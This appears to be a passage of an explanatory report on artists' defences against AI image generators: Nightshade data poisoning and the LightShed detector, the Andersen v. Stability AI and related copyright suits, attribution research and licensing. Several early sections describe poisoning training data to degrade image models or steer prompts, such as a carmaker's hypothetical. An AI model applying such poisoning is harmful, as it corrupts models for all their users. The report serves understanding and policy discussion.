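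The 99.98% figure applies only to detecting poison from a tool the researchers had studied. A new tool with a different kind of perturbation might escape detection, at least until someone trained a detector on it. Foerster and colleagues share their code only on request and for research, and they told the developers of the protection tools about their findings. In Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, Foerster said her team had considered much stronger perturbations but could not guarantee that nobody would break those too.

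Shan and colleagues argued that any filter would have to process millions or billions of pictures. That would be little obstacle for a large company, since even LAION had filtered that many.

Shan gave a better answer in November 2023, well before LightShed existed. He told Jon Keegan, in *Meet Nightshade*, that companies might learn to filter out poisoned pictures, but "we also win in those cases" because artists did not want them to train on that work anyway. On this view, a perfect detector turns Nightshade into an opt-out that companies respect out of self-interest. The argument holds if companies can only detect the poisoned pictures, but it fails if they can also clean and use them, which is the more damaging half of the LightShed result.

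### Has Nightshade harmed a commercial model?

There is no public evidence that it has. In March 2025, more than a year after Nightshade's release, OpenAI launched an image model in ChatGPT that could imitate the style of the animation house Studio Ghibli. The model showed no sign that poisoning had held the company back.

Proof would be hard to get, though, because companies rarely disclose their training data, and one that noticed a problem could filter the data or return to an earlier version without telling anyone. Shan told Keegan that companies said too little for him to know whether Nightshade worried them. He confirmed that it has no effect on pictures companies scraped before artists altered them. A company can keep using its old collection, but it will eventually need newer pictures.

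Small developers are probably the most exposed. A startup that updates an open model on 100,000 scraped pictures is working in conditions close to those of the experiments, while a company training on billions has far more clean data and more people to build filters. This suits the team's purpose, because the team thinks smaller companies in particular have no incentive to obey robots.txt. It also means the deterrent is weakest against the companies artists complain about most.

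### Deterrent or sabotage

In her newsletter the day after the story, Heikkilä wrote that such tools "could be a first step in tipping the power balance back to us". When Nightshade came out, DailyAI reported that others had likened it to a cyberattack on AI models. The developers replied that they wanted to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that paying artists for a licence would become a realistic alternative. They said they did not want to break models.

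The comparison with a cyberattack is imperfect, because artists who use Nightshade alter only their own pictures, and a company can avoid the poison by not training on them. But the developers' reply is also a little too simple, because their paper shows how to make a model useless for any prompt, and a poisoned base model gets worse for all its users, including those who never tried to copy an artist.

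People other than artists could also use the method. Keegan raised an example from the research paper in which a carmaker poisons models so that the prompt "luxury cars" produces pictures of Teslas. Shan compared this to digital copy protection, which companies have also misused, and accepted that there might be "some collateral damage". He thought the method was worth that risk because artists have so little power now.

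Keegan also asked whether Nightshade would start an arms race. Shan expected companies to look for countermeasures, and LightShed's developers now talk about improving attacks and defences together. As with Glaze, artists can't update the copies others have saved, while a company can run newer detectors on everything it has stored.

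## The copyright disputes: what she reported and what courts have decided since

Nightshade's developers hoped that poisoned pictures would make companies prefer paying artists to scraping their work. Copyright law determines whether companies have to pay, and courts have so far settled only parts of that question.

### Copying, models, outputs and style

The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) advises against treating everything from training to output as a single process, because that confuses the legal analysis. An artist's complaint about an image model involves several separate questions.

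To train a model, a company has to download pictures, and each download makes a copy. In the US, the dispute is then about whether this copying is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took and the effect on the market for it. They tend to favour "transformative" copying, which serves a new purpose.

It is less clear whether the finished model also contains copies. A model consists of numbers rather than picture files, but Gizmodo reported in 2023 that researchers had typed captions from the LAION data into Stable Diffusion and got back some of the original pictures, slightly distorted. If a court treats the model as a copy, anyone who distributes it could be infringing.

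A generated picture can infringe copyright if it reproduces protected parts of a particular painting by Rutkowski, but a new picture of a dragon in his style generally doesn't, because copyright doesn't protect style.

Glaze therefore addresses the problem that copyright helps with least. Nightshade targets copying for training, which courts may or may not allow. Neither tool depends on a judge agreeing with the artist. Even a ruling against Stability AI would do little about a stranger who fine-tunes a model at home, because the artist would first have to find that person.

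### The law in Heikkilä's articles

*This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* covered the law in both Britain and the US. Gill Dennis, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Heikkilä that scraping images in the UK to train an AI tool without the artist's consent could infringe copyright, since the exception covered only noncommercial purposes. Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion away but sold premium access through the DreamStudio platform. The article called the British exception "fair use", the American term. The British rule is narrower, covering text and data mining for noncommercial research, and the law firm Taylor Wessing described it as untested in this context.

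The British government planned at the time to allow commercial scraping too. Artists could not have opted out, but they could have chosen where to make their work available. Heikkilä suggested that they might move to subscriptions or pay-per-play, and Dennis saw a risk that they would withhold their work. The government dropped the plan in 2023.

For the US, she mentioned two court victories for companies that had copied on a large scale, but neither settles the matter. The case LinkedIn lost was about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a scraper can obey that law and still infringe copyright. The Google Books case did concern fair use, but Google had scanned the books for a search tool that shows short extracts, while an image model makes pictures that can compete with the originals.

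In July 2023 she argued in *How judges, not politicians, could dictate America's AI rules* that courts would be the first to limit AI in the US. Artists, authors and the picture agency Getty Images had already sued AI companies. *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024), a law review essay, cites her article and builds on it, arguing that when a judge rules on one claimant's injury, the decision also shapes how AI affects everyone else.

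An article from July 2024, which Currier (2024) excerpted on a copyright blog, described "copyright traps" from a team at Imperial College London. The traps are hidden text that writers and publishers add to their work to check later whether a model trained on it. Another article from that month, *AI companies are finally being forced to cough up for training data*, covered the record labels' lawsuits against the music generators Suno and Udio.

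In her November 2024 feature on Zhao's laboratory, Heikkilä expected a clear resolution to take years, and she has been right about the artists' case.

### Andersen v. Stability AI

Ortiz and Rutkowski, who both appear in Heikkilä's 2022 article, are plaintiffs in the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. In *The end of the beginning*, the artists' lawyer Matthew Butterick recounts that he and Joseph Saveri filed the complaint in January 2023 for Ortiz, Sarah Andersen and Kelly McKernan, against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of it that October. According to Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, he doubted that every output infringes merely because the training pictures may have been copied unlawfully, but he let the artists try again. In November they added seven more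 artists and another defendant, Runway AI, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion.

On the artists' second attempt, Orrick let all the copyright infringement claims proceed in a ruling on 12 August 2024. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, he found it plausible that the model is itself an infringing copy and that distributing it amounts to distributing the artists' works. Both theories depend on whether the works exist inside the model in some form, a question he left for later.

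The artists also accuse Stability AI of inducing others to infringe. The company replied that this only restated the claim of direct infringement. In a passage Sookman (2024) quotes, Orrick answered that how to classify the claim depends on how Stable Diffusion works and how other people use it, and that he would decide after both sides had exchanged evidence.

The artists make two claims only against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the US trademark law. They say Midjourney falsely implied their endorsement and took their trade dress, the distinctive look by which buyers recognise whose product they are seeing. The trade dress claim is the closest the case comes to protecting a style. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports that the endorsement claim depends on whether consumers are likely to be confused, and that Orrick applied the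 same reasoning to trade dress.

*The New Art Forgers* (Geddes, 2025) reports that the illustrator Tomer Hanuka found 400 generated images in his style on sale under his name. Confusion about who made them is easy to imagine, but it is harder to see when a Midjourney user types in an artist's name and knows that the artist didn't make the result.

By January 2026 there were eight plaintiffs. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), they estimated that the class includes millions of affected artists. They want damages and the destruction, or some other reasonable disposal, of all infringing copies. A court could order Stability AI to destroy its models on this basis, as Ortiz wanted, only if it accepted that a model is a copy.

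The same filing shows how slowly the evidence is emerging. Runway handed over more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B data. Stability AI supplied about 100 terabytes in over 260,000 files, and the artists complained that it came without any guide to how it was organized. The company replied that it normally kept the data that way. A magistrate judge had also ruled that data sets other than LAION's were irrelevant to the artists' copyright claims against Midjourney as written. In January 2026 the artists asked to amend their complaint, citing new evidence of copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt.

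The trial was first due to start in September 2026, then in April 2027, and now has no date. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), which follows these lawsuits, reported that Judge Orrick moved the main hearing from November 2026 to February 2027 at the request of the artists, who said they were struggling to find a machine learning expert willing to testify. On 28 September 2026 he postponed it again, to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At that hearing, he will consider whether the artists can sue as a class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. "I do not expect to grant any further continuances," he wrote.

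### The companies' defence

The companies deny that they owe the artists anything. In October 2026, three of them made similar arguments against EVOX Productions, which is suing over about 104,000 car photographs. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) summarises their arguments that training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that the outputs copy only a photographic "look".

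The fair use argument is serious. A company can say that it copied pictures to learn what dragons or oil paint generally look like, which is a different purpose from displaying or selling them. The point about a "look" rests on the settled rule that nobody owns a style. *ARTificial* (2024), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, also describes copyright as poorly suited to generative AI.

Companies can also blame their users, as Stability AI's Tom Mason did in Heikkilä's first article. The artist Sarp Kerem Yavuz (2024), in *Can artists protect their work by suing AI companies?*, agrees that users decide whose work to imitate, but he accepts that downloading pictures without consent may prove illegal. Blaming users answers a complaint about outputs but not one about training, because the company itself made the training copies before anyone typed a prompt.

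### Rulings in other cases

The most important American fair use decisions so far concern text. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies that had trained language models on books. Judge William Alsup called Anthropic's training "quintessentially transformative", as quoted by the International Publishers Association. The judge in Meta's case also found fair use but, according to Just Security, suggested that such training might be illegal in "most cases" because of the harm to the market for the originals. Illustrators could make the same argument about market harm, since many fear losing commissions to generated pictures.

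Alsup's ruling did not excuse Anthropic for obtaining some of the books from pirate sites. The company settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, Law360 reported in *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The payment is for pirated copies, so it doesn't establish that training itself requires a licence. It may also help visual artists less than its size suggests, because the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion came mostly from public web pages.

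ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS, finding that this was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI and left open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image model, Stable Diffusion, but dropped its training claim during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK. The court therefore never decided the main question, whether Dennis had been right in 2022 about scraping in the UK. In November 2025 Justice Joanna Smith ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" because the model does not store the pictures it was trained on. Getty won only on a narrow trademark point about early versions that had generated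 its watermark.

Her decision on the model doesn't bind Orrick, who is applying American law. Getty is also suing Stability AI in California, where a judge let most of its claims proceed in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026).

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. Film studios have an easier case over AI-generated images than most illustrators do, because a picture of a famous character can copy protected expression even if it doesn't match any film frame. In 2026 Midjourney tried to narrow the case using a Supreme Court ruling that limits internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, as Law360 reported in *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim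 Copyright Case*.

Midjourney has also won access to some information about the studios' own use of AI, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. In return, Midjourney must copy all the image and video data it used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage that the studios' lawyers control. A magistrate judge approved this arrangement in September 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026).

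None of these suits against image companies has produced a ruling on fair use. In March 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World identified only one AI training case likely to produce such a ruling that year, a dispute between Anthropic and music publishers.

### Can anyone trace a picture to an artist?

Artists who sue over outputs may have to show that a generated picture depends in part on their work. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, MIT researchers Dai and Gifford (2026) tested whether this can be shown. They treated a picture as attributable to an artist if the model would have made a noticeably different one without that artist's work.

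Testing this directly means retraining the model once for every artist. Dai and Gifford instead combined several smaller models, which they trained separately on overlapping parts of the data, and averaged their predictions. Suppose there are four small models and six artists, and each artist's work goes to a different pair of models. To remove an artist whose work went to models 1 and 2, the researchers switch both off. Every other artist's work also went to model 3 or model 4, so it still has an influence. They then generate the picture again from the same random noise and measure how much it changes:

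CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, y′ᵢ)

Here y is the original output, y′ᵢ is the version without artist i, and d is the distance between the two. CR, the "counterfactual radius", is the largest change that removing any one artist can cause, so a small CR means that no single artist made much difference.

The researchers built 24 of these combined models, using between 256 and 162,770 training images. The radius shrank as the number of images grew, whether they removed single images, all the photos of one person or an artist's whole output. They call this "attribution decay". One model, trained on 50,000 artworks, produced a picture whose closest match was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing everything by Jones barely changed the picture. The effect also appeared when the team retrained 1,282 small models in the ordinary way, so it wasn't caused by the combined models' unusual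 design.

Wright (2026) reported in *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* that linking an output to a particular artist is "impossible", which goes further than the study. In a test with simple black-and-white images of digits, only 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed exactly the same whatever the researchers removed. The researchers also acknowledge that commercial models sometimes produce near-identical copies of training pictures, at a rate of roughly one in a million.

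The study's experiments with text prompts used photos of faces, so they also did not test the case that worries artists most, in which someone types in a living artist's name. If every picture with Greg Rutkowski's name in its caption were removed from the training data, his name would probably lose much of its effect as a prompt, though other people's imitations might preserve some of it.

Dai and Gifford suggest that a company could use unattributability to dispute "access", the part of an infringement claim about whether the accused had a chance to copy the work. That defence seems weak when there is proof that the company downloaded the picture. Gifford also told MIT, in *When AI art has no author* (2026), that companies would have to change their models before relying on the method. In the same article, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, concluded that courts will need other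 ways to assess copying.

The finding also doesn't excuse the training, as Yavuz (2026) points out in *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*. Dai told him that the argument also changes if every artist joins a class action, because the model wouldn't exist without any of their work. The Andersen plaintiffs want to represent millions of people, so their case could come close to that if Orrick approves the class.

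### Has poisoning led to licences?

The Nightshade paper suggested that poisoning could encourage companies and rights holders to negotiate licences, and PhilSTAR Tech reported this suggestion. Junfeng Yang had expressed a similar hope in Heikkilä's October 2023 article.

Several important image deals came too early for Nightshade to have caused them. Shutterstock began licensing pictures to OpenAI in 2021 and signed a new six-year agreement in July 2023. Adobe launched its Firefly image generator, trained largely on its own stock library, in March 2023. Getty and Nvidia released a generator built on Getty's own pictures that September, a month before Heikkilä's story. These companies were selling reliable supply and protection from lawsuits. No public evidence connects later deals to poisoning either.

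Lawsuits have a better record. Universal Music and Warner Music both settled with Udio in late 2025 and agreed to license music to it, and Warner reached a similar deal with Suno. Heikkilä had covered the start of those disputes in July 2024. Licences may also strengthen the lawsuits. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the growing market for training data undermines the fair use defence, because a company that trains without paying may be depriving owners of income.

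Even a successful licensing market might pay individual artists very little. Another article in Tech Policy Press illustrates this with Stable Diffusion, which was trained on more than two billion images. Stability AI had raised about $100 million by early 2023. Dividing all of that among the images' owners would have paid them about five cents per picture, or $25 for an illustrator with 500 pictures in the data.
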